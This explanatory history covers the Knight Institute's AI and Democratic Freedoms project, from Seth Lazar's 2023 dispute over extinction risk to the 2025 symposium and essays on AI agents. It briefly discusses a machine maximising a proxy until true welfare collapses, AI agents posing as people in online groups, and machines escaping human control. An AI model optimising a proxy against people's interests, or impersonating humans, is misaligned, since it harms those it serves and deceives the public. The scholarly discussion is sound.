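# How the Knight Institute's AI and Democratic Freedoms Project Began and How It Framed AI Risk

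## The organisers and the 2023 dispute over AI and human extinction

Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms is a research project of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It began in 2024 and concerns how advanced AI could affect democratic freedoms, meaning the civil and political liberties that democracies protect and the right to stable, functioning democratic institutions. Katy Glenn Bass, the institute's research director, and the philosopher Seth Lazar, then its senior AI advisor, chose the papers, which led to a symposium in April 2025 and a series of essays.

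Before joining the project, Lazar took part in a public dispute over AI risk. In May 2023 several hundred AI researchers and executives declared that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar and two colleagues replied the same day that other dangers were as important and more urgent. Some of the project's later themes appear in that reply.

### The institute, Glenn Bass and Lazar

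Columbia University and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation set up the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2016 as an independent non-profit. Columbia announced at the time that each would contribute $5 million in operating funds and $25 million in endowment. The institute takes its name from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from restricting speech, the press, religion, peaceful assembly and petitions. It goes to court, does research and argues for changes in policy. Its *Our Mission* lists "effective self-government" among the things a system of free expression should foster.

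That wider aim helps to explain why a free-speech organisation would study AI, because First Amendment law places few limits on private companies. Glenn Bass described the problem in *Who Gets to Speak?*, a November 2025 interview with Madeline Senate. Courts developed the law to protect people's rights mainly from the government, but almost all communication now runs on platforms that companies own. When a company decides what its users may see, the government isn't acting, so the First Amendment, Bass said, "doesn't have a lot of work to do there".

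Glenn Bass runs the institute's research programme. A lawyer by training, she came from PEN America, a non-profit that defends writers and journalists, where she supervised reports on subjects such as mass surveillance and attacks on the press. She has since organised eight major symposia with visiting scholars, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Katy Glenn Bass*, and the programme has produced more than 60 essays. The AI project follows the same format, with Lazar as the outside partner.

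Lazar worked on the ethics of war, self-defence and risk before he turned to computing. At the Australian National University (ANU) he founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which applies moral and political philosophy to AI. According to the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Seth Lazar*, his funders have included Google, OpenAI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs work on existential risk. He has also criticised both the companies and the talk of extinction.

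Lazar has since changed universities. In June 2026, Leiter Reports' *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy* (2026) announced that he had accepted a post at the Johns Hopkins school in Washington, starting that autumn. His *Curriculum Vitae* is consistent with this, listing 2026 as the last year of his ANU professorship. The MINT Lab website dates the lab's move to January 2025, which conflicts with both documents.

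A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and produce computer code. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little direct human supervision.

### The statement and the reply

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported that more than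 350 people had signed at release, but that Yann LeCun of Meta, another Turing Award winner, had not.

Extinction is the plainest case of an existential risk, which is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The people behind the statement also recognised other harms, so the disagreement was mostly about which risks should come first. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they acknowledged a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explained that the most severe ones were hard to raise in public. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate problems.

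Lazar wrote his answer, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), with Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who developed the argument further in later essays. It began with the phrase "risks from AI", which they took to imply a machine acting on its own. They argued that people who misuse AI or use it carelessly would do harm first, and that a "rogue human" with AI's help was far more likely to do whatever harm a rogue system might, and much earlier. The argument is a good one for harms that somebody might want to cause, such as an attack on a power grid. It is weaker for a gradual loss of human control, which could happen without anyone intending it. Even where the argument holds, showing that one threat will come sooner does not make the later one smaller.

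They then argued that the greatest dangers of past technologies came from people who used their control of a technology to gather wealth and influence, and that the executives who had signed were in the best position to do that again. Rules against future rogue AI, they warned, could "further cement their power". The three did not explain how, but rules usually have this effect by raising costs, since a large company can pay for licences and safety tests that a newcomer or a volunteer project cannot afford.

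Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems, or the next ones, could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. The alternative was that the signatories expected the danger only after some scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories held this second view, and concluded that harms already under way should have priority. They named inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies to undermine "individual and collective freedom". They also saw dealing with these harms as a test, since a society that avoids the hard work on present risks gives little reason to trust it with future ones.

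Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation but not to dominate it. They accepted the precautionary principle and called for institutions that could reduce existing risks and adapt to new ones. They also asked whether "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all" existed anywhere.

A defender of the statement soon published a rebuttal. It argued that extinction, whether caused by a machine or a malicious person, ranks above inequality and concentrated power because a society can recover from those. The defender added that many experts expected human-level AI within a few decades, and that work on such a hard problem needs to start early. No company could achieve anything by stopping alone, in the defender's view, because a less careful rival would take the lead. The companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on, whatever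 the others do, although all would do better if all stopped. The defender therefore called for an international remedy, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The rebuttal also defended the signatories' motives, citing Hinton, who had given up a well-paid position at Google to speak freely.

The point about an early start directly addresses the dilemma, since work on a danger can be urgent even if the danger is years away. The point about rivals addresses only half of the challenge to the executives, because a handover to national governments would take the decision away from single companies, leaving only rivalry between states.

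The irreversibility of extinction is a weaker argument than it seems, because it is also disputed whether a society can recover from concentrated power. A government or company with very capable AI might be extremely hard to remove. Severity also has to be weighed against probability, and neither side gave a number for the chance of extinction. The defence of motives does not address the criticism, since sincere people can also write rules that entrench large companies. The rebuttal also left the question about a democratic majority unanswered.

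The complaint about attention was still being made two years later, when Kasirzadeh (2025) argued in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that the extinction scenario sidelines the engineers repairing today's brittle systems and makes practical lawmakers wary of the whole subject.

### The Science editorial and the Stanford workshop

In July 2023 Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published the editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. They noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current products. Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on the most capable models and was planning a summit. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical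 approach could limit current and potential dangers.

Sociotechnical AI safety means studying the risks of an AI system together with the people, incentives and institutions around it. An engineer might test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. A sociotechnical researcher would also look at who sells the chatbot, what the seller gains from lax settings, and who suffers when it goes wrong. In the May dispute, Lazar had ranked present harms above future ones, but in the editorial he and Nelson proposed one method for both.

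The first large attempt to put this into practice was a workshop that the MINT Lab and two Stanford centres hosted at Stanford University on 16 and 17 November 2023. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes its purpose as a conversation between AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Lazar opened the workshop by claiming that goals like "safety" need deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. Shazeda Ahmed, of the University of California, Los Angeles, then portrayed the AI safety community as a close-knit culture with its own forums, forecasting sites and vocabulary, and strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The discussion returned several times to how this closeness leaves outsiders with little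 say.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a mathematical reason to let them in. He and Simon Zhuang had studied a machine that maximises a proxy for a person's welfare, where the proxy contains only some of the features of the world that the person's welfare depends on, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. They had shown that, under mild assumptions, the person's true welfare eventually becomes arbitrarily low, because the machine keeps taking value from the missing features to raise the ones in the proxy.

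Each feature can also stand for the interests of a different person. The same mathematics then implies that anyone the designers leave out will end up worse off than before, rather than just missing a share of the benefits. Some in the audience doubted how well this applies to real systems. The proof treats the features as independent, and if people's interests tend to rise together, the conclusion may fail.

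Two AI companies presented attempts to include more people in setting rules for their models. Researchers at Google DeepMind had held focus groups with members of four groups marginalised in the United States and drawn up rules for a model from what the participants said. Anthropic and a partner organisation had asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's own and showed slightly less bias.

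The audience questioned how much legitimacy the focus groups could confer when a leading developer had organised them and its researchers still wrote the final rules. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, Lazar and other participants were already planning more such events. Catastrophic risk also stayed on Lazar's agenda. The MINT Lab lists a March 2024 workshop at the ANU on how AI could lead to it.

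### Self-government and an AI that obeys

Early in 2024 Lazar returned to the question of whether democracies want such systems, this time with Alex Pascal, who had helped to lead the Biden administration's policy on AI and on democracy until June 2023. The cover of their paper, *AGI and Democracy*, is dated March 2023, which cannot be right. *AGI and Democracy* discusses 2023 as a finished year and links to a news story from January 2024, and the two had published an earlier version, *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, on 13 February 2024.

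Lazar and Pascal define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a computational system that can perform any cognitive function humans now perform, at the level of the median human or better. They thought existing systems were "undoubtedly far" from this. The MINT Lab has since revised that view and now writes on its website, "Under some definitions, we already have AGI".

Lazar and Pascal objected first that a few people at a few companies were deciding to pursue a technology that would affect everyone, while the public debate had covered only the guardrails. They wanted citizens to decide whether to build AGI at all, and cited human cloning as a technology that societies had chosen to hold back. They gave some credit to experiments like those Anthropic had shown at Stanford, but insisted that democratic inputs differ from democratic control, because whoever invites the inputs still sets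 the agenda. They proposed a well-funded public counterpart to commercial research.

In their main argument, Lazar and Pascal assume the companies' best case, in which engineers succeed and AGI is safe and does what people ask. They argue that it will be better than most humans at cognitive tasks. Governing, which they describe as designing, implementing and enforcing the rules of a community or institution, consists largely of such tasks, so clubs, schools, employers and government agencies will have good reason to hand the work over. Once people rely on AGI to carry out tasks, they will be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and then to let it set their priorities. As problems arrive faster than anyone can follow, they may eventually give it general authority to act for them. Lazar and Pascal call this process, which doesn't require any machine to rebel, "an absent-minded walk down a political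 primrose path".

Lazar and Pascal argued that letting people keep the final say over AGI would not be enough. They cited decades of research on automation showing that when a machine does the routine work and a human has to step in at critical moments, the human predictably fails to do so, and a control that nobody uses gives no protection. Having one AGI supervise another would not help either, because they require people in democratic institutions to do the controlling.

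The hardest step in the argument to accept is the one from carrying out tasks to setting priorities. Democracies already delegate considerable power to bodies such as central banks and can still take it back. Research on automation is mostly about people operating machines, and an electorate with parties, courts and a press may be better than they are at noticing what it has given away. Lazar and Pascal were themselves cautious on this point, writing that deference to AGI would grow worse, "perhaps irreversibly so".

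If it did prove irreversible, though, it would be an existential risk in the broad sense, because humanity would have permanently lost control of its future, even without anyone dying. By early 2024, Lazar had moved far away from the focus on extinction and machines turning on their makers, but much less from the worry about permanent loss.

### The institute's own start with AI

The Knight Institute had meanwhile come to AI through questions about speech. On 20 February 2024, a week after the first version of Lazar and Pascal's essay, it held a one-day symposium with Columbia's engineering school. The announcement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse* (2024), mentions predictions of a flood of disinformation and of threats to free elections. Jameel Jaffer, the institute's executive director, and Shih-Fu Chang, the engineering dean, expressed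 a similar concern in the programme, Columbia Engineering's *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse* (2024). They wrote that public discourse "was once an entirely human activity" but that machines now took part in it.

Narayanan spoke on the panel about empirical and technological questions. Glenn Bass moderated the other panel, on information integrity, trustworthiness and the First Amendment, and the security expert Bruce Schneier gave a keynote on AI and trust. The sessions dealt largely with what language models produce and whether people can rely on it. None of their titles mentions AI agents or handing government over to AI. Lazar brought those subjects with him when the institute appointed him its senior AI advisor for 2024–25.

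## The 2024 call for abstracts and how it defined the problem

The Knight Institute (2024) announced on 2 August 2024, in *Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor*, that Lazar would start immediately and stay for the academic year. Jameel Jaffer said the aim was to ensure that new AI tools "are built and governed in ways that support, rather than undermine, democracy". He expected to involve Lazar in the institute's lawsuits, policy work and public education as well as its research.

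Lazar was more specific about the danger, saying that AI's effects on democracy "may far outstrip its current contribution to misinformation and polarization" as more effective and "functionally autonomous" systems spread through economic and political life. He was concerned with the actions AI systems might take, while the institute's February symposium had dealt mainly with the content they generate. He also wanted to help sociotechnical AI safety grow as a field.

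### How the project was to work

In its call for abstracts, the Knight Institute asked people from any discipline to send proposals of 500 to 1,000 words by 20 September 2024. Lazar and Glenn Bass would choose among the proposals, with help from other staff and scholars. They planned for 12 to 16 papers of 6,000 to 8,000 words, and offered an honorarium of $6,000 per paper, which co-authors would split.

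The authors would first meet in New York on 18 and 19 November, at a closed workshop where everyone would have read the drafts beforehand. They would then revise their papers and present them, preferably after peer review, at a public event at Columbia on 10 and 11 April 2025. The institute planned to notify authors by the end of September and wanted full drafts by 25 October, a tight schedule that favoured people already working on the subject.

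The call listed twelve confirmed participants, with more to follow. Several worked on politics or law, including the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han of Johns Hopkins University, the legal scholar Spencer Overton of George Washington University, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Narayanan and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University are computer scientists, Daniel Susskind of King's College London is an economist, and M.H. Tessler came from Google DeepMind. Narayanan and Nelson had each written with Lazar during the disputes of 2023. None of the twelve came from an organisation devoted to existential risk. The press statement had also mentioned people from the national AI safety institutes, but none were on this first list.

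The institute published the call without a byline, so it is hard to tell who wrote it. Glenn Bass is named as an author of several other calls in the Knight Institute's *Institute Update*, but at least one more has no byline either, so the omission is weak evidence of who wrote this one. The text suggests that Lazar did. Five of the 38 references are to his own work, and one of the most distinctive sentences is close to something he said in the press statement. Visiting scholars also keep "ultimate editorial control" of their projects, according to the institute's *About the Research Program*. That rule probably covered Lazar, since the institute lists this symposium among those that Glenn Bass organised with visiting scholars.

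The Knight First Amendment Institute says Glenn Bass is responsible for conceiving and carrying out all of its research initiatives, so she very likely helped shape this one, but neither the call nor the press statement quotes her. The closest thing to a personal view from her that year is in *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse*, Bernard's (2024) report on the February symposium. Glenn Bass said there that universities often value interdisciplinary work less than conventional research, which holds back a subject that depends on it. She also warned against assuming that generative AI is harder to work through than earlier media crises, or that people are now worse equipped to do so. Her view was calmer than the one Lazar gave in August.

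### Democratic freedoms and what they depend on

The organisers defined democratic freedoms as "including at least" civil and political liberties and the right to working democratic institutions, which leaves room for other freedoms. The two cover different kinds of damage. A government that jails a critic violates a liberty, but a country could also lose its working institutions while everyone remained free to speak and vote, for example if people could no longer agree on who had won an election. Including the right to working institutions also helps the definition cover threats from companies, which can weaken those institutions without breaking any rule that binds the government.

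The organisers wrote in the call that these freedoms were already in deep trouble around the world. Preserving and restoring them depended on epistemic, economic, infrastructural, institutional and cultural conditions, each of which advanced AI might put under stress. AI could therefore do serious damage without anyone using it to attack democracy.

The epistemic precondition concerns people's ability to find out what is true. The organisers expected people to rely more on AI assistants to navigate "tidal waves of misinformation and AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated content). They warned that this reliance could create "single points of potentially critical failure and control". If millions of people get their news through one assistant, a single error can reach all of them, and whoever runs the assistant can influence them all.

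Speakers at the February symposium had given examples of how this could happen without bad intent. Bernard reported that Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford described a common training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. His group had found that it tends to push models towards the more liberal opinions common among highly educated Americans. Camille François, a lecturer at Columbia, said chatbots might give citizens incorrect information about voting. The danger would be smaller if people used many different assistants, but companies that train them in similar ways might still build in the same faults.

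The organisers expected advanced AI to "radically concentrate resources and power", including power over compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on), and so make companies harder for democracies to govern. Weyl and Allen (2024), whom they cited, argued in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* that the huge investment needed to develop these models and the race between developers could concentrate power in public or private hands that answer to no electorate. The organisers also mentioned economic upheaval, and conflicts over resources that might follow from AI's environmental costs. The claim about conflicts is the least supported in the passage, because their only reference for it is a study of AI's energy use, and high energy use does not lead to conflict by itself.

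The infrastructural example was cybersecurity, because democratic freedoms depend on computer networks. An attacker may need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair every serious one. AI can speed up both attack and defence, so the outcome depends partly on whether repairs keep pace with discoveries. The organisers cited evidence that agents using a language model to plan and carry out actions could hack websites on their own. They also cited a more optimistic article by Schneier and left the question open.

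The organisers thought that AI was already helping to undermine civil and political liberties and the institutions that protect them, and that more advanced systems would "supercharge" surveillance by states and companies. They did not explain how, but an obvious way is by lowering its cost. A police force that once needed an officer to listen to each recorded call could have a model go through all of them.

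The last precondition is cultural. The organisers began with the effect of social media on social cohesion, then turned to AI companions, which people talk to as they would to a friend and which might make "one-to-one radicalization" possible. An AI system could hold millions of conversations a day, each adapted to the listener, while a human recruiter can hold only a few. The organisers added that widespread job losses could help extremist ideologies spread, so economic damage could also cause cultural damage. They cited research on polarisation through social media but none on radicalisation by AI companions, which was conjecture.

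This argument shows that AI could strain democracy in several ways at once, but not how much strain a democracy can take or which of the five preconditions is most at risk. The organisers acknowledged that nothing about AI's future was certain and that progress might level off. For this they cited three papers on weaknesses in planning and reasoning in models that are now several generations old. Despite this uncertainty, they considered it crucial to anticipate threats in order to prevent or reduce them. They asked for work that aimed mainly to reduce the risks, drew on a range of values, and considered social as well as technical remedies.

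### The four groups of questions

To prompt ideas, the organisers suggested questions about aims, threats, interventions and methods. The first group began by asking what it means for an AI system to be safe. The organisers wrote that to answer this, researchers would need an ideal of what a society with advanced AI should look like, so they could tell how AI might cause a society to fall short of it. This idea of safety is much broader than the absence of accidents, and people who want different societies will disagree about which systems are safe. The organisers therefore asked for ways of finding out what the public wants, and for systems and institutions that would give democracies meaningful control of AI.

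The call for abstracts suggested that AI might help with public deliberation, citing an experiment in which Anthropic asked Americans to vote on principles for a model. This was almost the only benefit to democracy it mentioned. The Knight Institute gave benefits more prominence on its project page, where it described a study of how advanced AI "may harm, or help strengthen, democratic freedoms".

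The organisers also assumed in their questions about aims that advanced AI would arrive. They asked which freedoms to pursue in "a world infused with advanced AI". In a paper earlier that year, Lazar and Pascal had asked whether citizens wanted AGI at all. The organisers cited that paper on democratic control, and control could certainly include a refusal to build, but they did not directly ask whether citizens wanted AGI.

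The second group of questions covered threats in the "near- to mid-term". The organisers asked whether governments could use advanced AI to undermine civil liberties, at home or across borders, and how credible worries about generative AI and online public debate were. They also asked whether AI agents might undermine the "epistemic or associative foundations of democracy". The associative foundations are the groups in which people act together, such as parties, unions, churches and local clubs. Agents could weaken these, for example, by joining online groups in large numbers while posing as people, so that members could no longer trust that they were organising with one another.

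The organisers also asked whether these concerns were overblown, and gave two possible reasons. One was that democracies might have their own "homeostatic systems" for managing rapid technological change, much as a body keeps its temperature steady, in which case they can be fairly relaxed about AI. This is close to Glenn Bass's remark about earlier media crises, although the similarity does not establish that she wrote it. The other was that the real threats to democracy might lie much deeper than any new technology, in which case democracies may be in serious trouble and AI is a distraction from the causes. The organisers also wanted better ways to estimate the probability of the threats, which both sides of the argument over extinction had lacked.

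They welcomed work on interventions, including the design and testing of AI systems and technical tools for governing them. They also listed lawsuits, civil liability, investigative journalism, market design and "strategic resilience". Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt and recover. They also suggested norm entrepreneurship, in which people campaign for a new standard of behaviour until others accept it. Some of these remedies, such as lawsuits and journalism, can begin without a new law or the cooperation of an AI company. The list did not include a pause in AI development, but the call was broad enough to allow a paper on one.

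In the questions about methods, the organisers asked what conditions such research needs and invited criticism of AI safety and related fields. They cited work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety, the subject of her talk at Stanford. They were also willing to pay for papers that proposed a different agenda for sociotechnical AI safety, the approach they were trying to establish, or that argued for "displacing it".

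### Agents, speech and distant risks

Parts of the call support reading it as an invitation to study how AI agents threaten free speech and association, as an alternative to studying existential risk. The organisers opened by stating that AI systems able to take consequential series of actions without direct human supervision were now feasible. They cited Lazar's *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) in support, and again on AI assistants. In it, Lazar argued that language models would probably affect society more as the "executive centre" of systems with tools for learning about the world and acting on it than as text generators.

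But the call explicitly mentions agents again only in its question about democracy's foundations. Many of its other examples, such as surveillance, concentrated wealth and polarisation, could get worse without agents. Lazar's August statement emphasises autonomous systems more than the call does.

Association does appear in the call, both in that question and in a prediction of profound changes to people's "associative lives", but the words "speech" and "election" do not. The call covers speech only indirectly, through civil liberties and the digital public sphere, and elections only through political liberties and institutions. This is unusual for an institute that is named after the First Amendment and had organised its previous AI event around free speech and public discourse. But it fits a project about the conditions that make self-government possible, since free expression is only one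 of them.

The call also does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The organisers wanted researchers to look towards the horizon "without becoming obsessed with what lies beyond it". In August, Lazar had gone slightly further, saying that the work required looking "somewhat over the horizon" without being "wholly absorbed in more distant risks". Both statements limit how much attention distant risks should get without denying that they are real, a position Lazar had also taken in the 2023 dispute.

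The organisers did not explain where the horizon was. "Near- to mid-term" suggests a number of years, but in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published in April 2025, Lazar described the horizon as the range of possible worlds that can be "reasonably well-understood" from present knowledge of AI and society. On that definition, a danger beyond the horizon could still be likely, or even close, but researchers would know too little to say much about it.

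The reference list also weakens the contrast with existential risk. The organisers cited Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, twice, once on threats to democratic freedoms and once on democratic control. Bengio had signed the extinction statement, and he opened this essay by asking whether people should fear AI for its potential to disempower humanity or even drive it to extinction. He also warned, in a passage quoted in the Journal of Democracy's *AI's High-Stakes Risks for Democracy*, that a few people in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, which he called a "blatant contradiction" of the principle of democracy. The organisers shared his fear of concentrated power, but they wrote about advanced AI without assuming it would be superhuman.

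They also kept the word "safety", which Lazar and Nelson had tried to broaden in *Science*. Their citations on the sociotechnical approach include *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues. Its co-authors include Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter on AI in March 2023 that Bengio signed.

Someone concerned mainly with existential risk could therefore have submitted an abstract without changing the subject much. For example, a paper on how AI might help governments permanently end self-government would have fit the questions about civil liberties. It would have been harder to fit a paper on a machine escaping human control, unless the paper showed that this was a near- or mid-term threat to democratic institutions.

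## How the 2025 symposium and essays treated AI agents and democratic freedoms

In the call, AI agents had explicitly come up in only one of the suggested questions. By the time the organisers held the symposium, on 10 and 11 April 2025, agents had a panel of their own. The event took place at Columbia and online, with the university's engineering school as co-sponsor. The keynote speakers were Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, a former White House adviser on AI, and the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Sobieski (2025), in a message to a discussion group on civic technology, listed the seven panels:

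1. Regulating AI in a Time of Democratic Upheaval
2. AI Agents' Democratic and Economic Impacts
3. Evaluation and Design of Safe AI
4. Using AI to Enhance Democracy
5. Reframing AI in the Digital Public Sphere
6. AI, Freedom of Expression, and Democratic Backsliding
7. Transitions to Transformative AI

The description of the second panel repeats Lazar's view that language models will affect society most by powering software agents. The fourth and fifth panels gave much more attention than the call did to how AI might help democracy, by bringing people closer to agreement or improving online public debate.

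The sixth panel returned to free speech, the institute's original subject, although the call had not used the word "speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* (2025) describes two pressures on free expression. Companies train their models partly to avoid liability and embarrassment, which affects what people can express with the models' help. Researchers who study AI risks also faced "unprecedented political intervention" in their work. The first pressure is awkward for a project on AI safety, because measures that make a model safer may also limit what its users can express.

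The seventh panel was about AI that would change society far more deeply than existing systems. The organisers thought such AI might arrive within the decade if progress continued. They gave it a full session, although they had warned researchers in the call against becoming obsessed with what lies beyond the horizon, where many people would place it.

### The essays

The Knight Institute's project page lists about a dozen essays, at the low end of the 12 to 16 papers the organisers had planned. Two are directly about agents. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) examines what agents could do to democracy, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale for how independently an agent works. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) criticises research on improving democracy with AI for its strong and often unstated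 assumptions about how democracy works.

The table sorts these and seven other essays under the call's four groups of questions, although several would fit under more than one. Most of the titles come from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Group | Essay | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Tessler and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* | Using language models to support public deliberation |
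| Threats | Lazar and Cuéllar | How agents may affect democratic values |
| Threats | Susskind, *What Will Remain for People to Do?* | The future of work |
| Threats | Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | How quickly AI will change society |
| Interventions | Feng and colleagues | Choosing how much autonomy an agent has |
| Interventions | Ibrahim and colleagues, *Towards Interactive Evaluations* | Testing for harms that develop over repeated use |
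| Interventions | Kim and colleagues, *The AI Power Disparity Index* | Measuring who has the power to shape AI |
| Interventions | Mulligan and colleagues, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* | Governing AI risks in the public interest |
| Methods | *Anticipatory AI Ethics* | How to study harms in advance |
| Methods | Farrell and Han | Bringing politics back into debates about AI |

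Eight of the ten essays have at least one author who was already a confirmed participant when the organisers published the call, so the open competition seems to have brought in few newcomers. Lazar wrote or co-wrote three. None of the ten is mainly about lawsuits or investigative journalism, although the call invited papers on both and the institute itself litigates. Glenn Bass wrote none of the essays, but Lazar and Cuéllar thank her for comments on theirs.

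### Why Lazar thought reacting would be too late

Anticipatory ethics means identifying the ethical problems of a technology before it is widely used, so that people can still change its design and governance. Lazar defended the practice in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, dated two weeks after the symposium. He argued that if a technology can do serious harm before anyone has worked out a remedy, its designers need to reduce the risk in advance.

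Lazar thought this kind of work was most useful where progress is fast, discoveries can reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence them. He acknowledged that the claim about quick adoption was contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their essay that research often takes a long time to reach widely used products. Lazar replied that every sector of society already depends on computer systems owned or controlled by companies that conduct or fund advanced AI research, so these companies can deliver a new model as an update. Google's original search algorithm took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users, but by 2010 Facebook could apply new research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months. A company can change its own product this quickly, but a hospital or a court may take much longer to reorganise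 its work around AI.

Lazar's main evidence that early warnings help comes from research on discrimination. Researchers showed that carelessly applied machine learning would produce biased decisions, and suggested ways to prevent it. He credits them with keeping the harm so far smaller than their findings might have led people to fear. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, and anyone whose prediction failed could make the same argument.

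Lazar accepted that such predictions have a poor record. Forecasters had expected "filter bubbles" to cut people off from opposing views online, and had expected AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions. He blamed technological determinism, the belief that one can predict a technology's effects from its properties alone, and saw the same error in much of the theory of existential risk.

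Lazar introduced the technological horizon, the limit of what researchers can reasonably understand from present knowledge, to avoid this error. Within that limit, researchers should study only plausible extensions of existing AI and hold society's present institutions roughly fixed. They should then ask whether a particular feature of the technology makes a given harm or benefit more likely, without trying to predict the overall result. For example, because agents greatly extend what their owners can do and a few large platform companies dominate the digital economy, he concluded that agents would tend to concentrate power further, though other forces might offset this.

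The horizon rules out few subjects and mainly limits how confidently anyone should write about them. Lazar defined transformative AI as AI that rapidly changes almost every sector of society and has capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He thought such AI was probably within the horizon, because he saw a real chance of it within a decade and expected it to resemble current systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a broadly similar world. He also recognised that if AI changes almost every sector, researchers can't assume institutions will stay the same for long.

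He thought the most cautious way to study transformative AI was to examine the companies' own plans. A company trying to build a safe superintelligence without considering how people could control it democratically is already putting democratic freedoms at risk. Philosophers could also look for assumptions that would stop being true. Many political theories, for example, assume that people have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another, but software agents could copy themselves or merge.

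Lazar also rejected the complaint that attention to future risks distracts from current harms, calling it "wrong on every level". He wrote that future risks might be more serious, and that whether one cause draws attention from another is an empirical question. In 2023, he and his colleagues had argued that current harms should have priority. He had since moved closer to his critics on that point, though he still objected to work that considered only the worst outcomes.

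### Democratic values and the anatomy of an agent

Lazar and Cuéllar applied this method to AI agents in September 2025. They began by noting that the share of the world's people living in democracies fell from 52% in 2016 (3.9 billion of 7.5 billion) to 28% by 2024 (2.3 billion of 8.2 billion).

They focused on two values that institutions are supposed to serve. The first is a suitable mix of taking part in decisions and delegating them, and the second is democratic freedoms. They did not want to judge agents only by whether democracies collapse, because much can go wrong before that. They were also wary of concentrating on elections, because many things influence a result and a tool that gives one side an advantage this time will probably be available to the other side next time.

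The call had mentioned civil and political liberties only in general terms. Lazar and Cuéllar listed them: freedom of thought, speech, association and assembly, and the right to vote and run for office. They also replaced the call's right to stable institutions with collective self-determination, through fair elections and institutions that carry out voters' will. Collective self-determination is a more demanding standard, since a stable and efficient government could still ignore its voters. It also makes private power a more direct concern, because citizens don't rule themselves if unelected companies set many of the terms they live under.

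A language model agent is an agent in which a large language model plans and selects the actions. The model can't do this alone, because it has no memory of its own and only responds to prompts, so developers add software called scaffolding. Perceptual scaffolding brings in information, including the user's instructions. Action scaffolding lets the model act, for example by running code it has written. Cognitive scaffolding supports its reasoning with tools such as memory and programs that check its plans.

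Suppose someone asks an agent to find cheaper home insurance. The perceptual software passes the request and the contents of insurers' websites to the model. The model decides which quotes to get, the action software fills in the forms, and the memory stores the prices so the model can compare them and change its plan. Under this definition, Meta's Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy, was not a language model agent, because its language model handled only communication.

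Lazar and Cuéllar assumed that companies would soon build agents that match competent or expert humans at a wide range of tasks. These agents would have high task-autonomy, which is the ability to complete a given task without supervision, but limited role-autonomy, which is the ability to fill a whole job, including choosing the tasks. The insurance agent has a good deal of task-autonomy, but it would need more role-autonomy to manage a household's finances and notice for itself that the policy was too expensive. They excluded fully role-autonomous agents and superhuman AI researchers, although they thought much of their analysis would apply to the former. They also allowed that it might be years before agents were reliable enough for important work.

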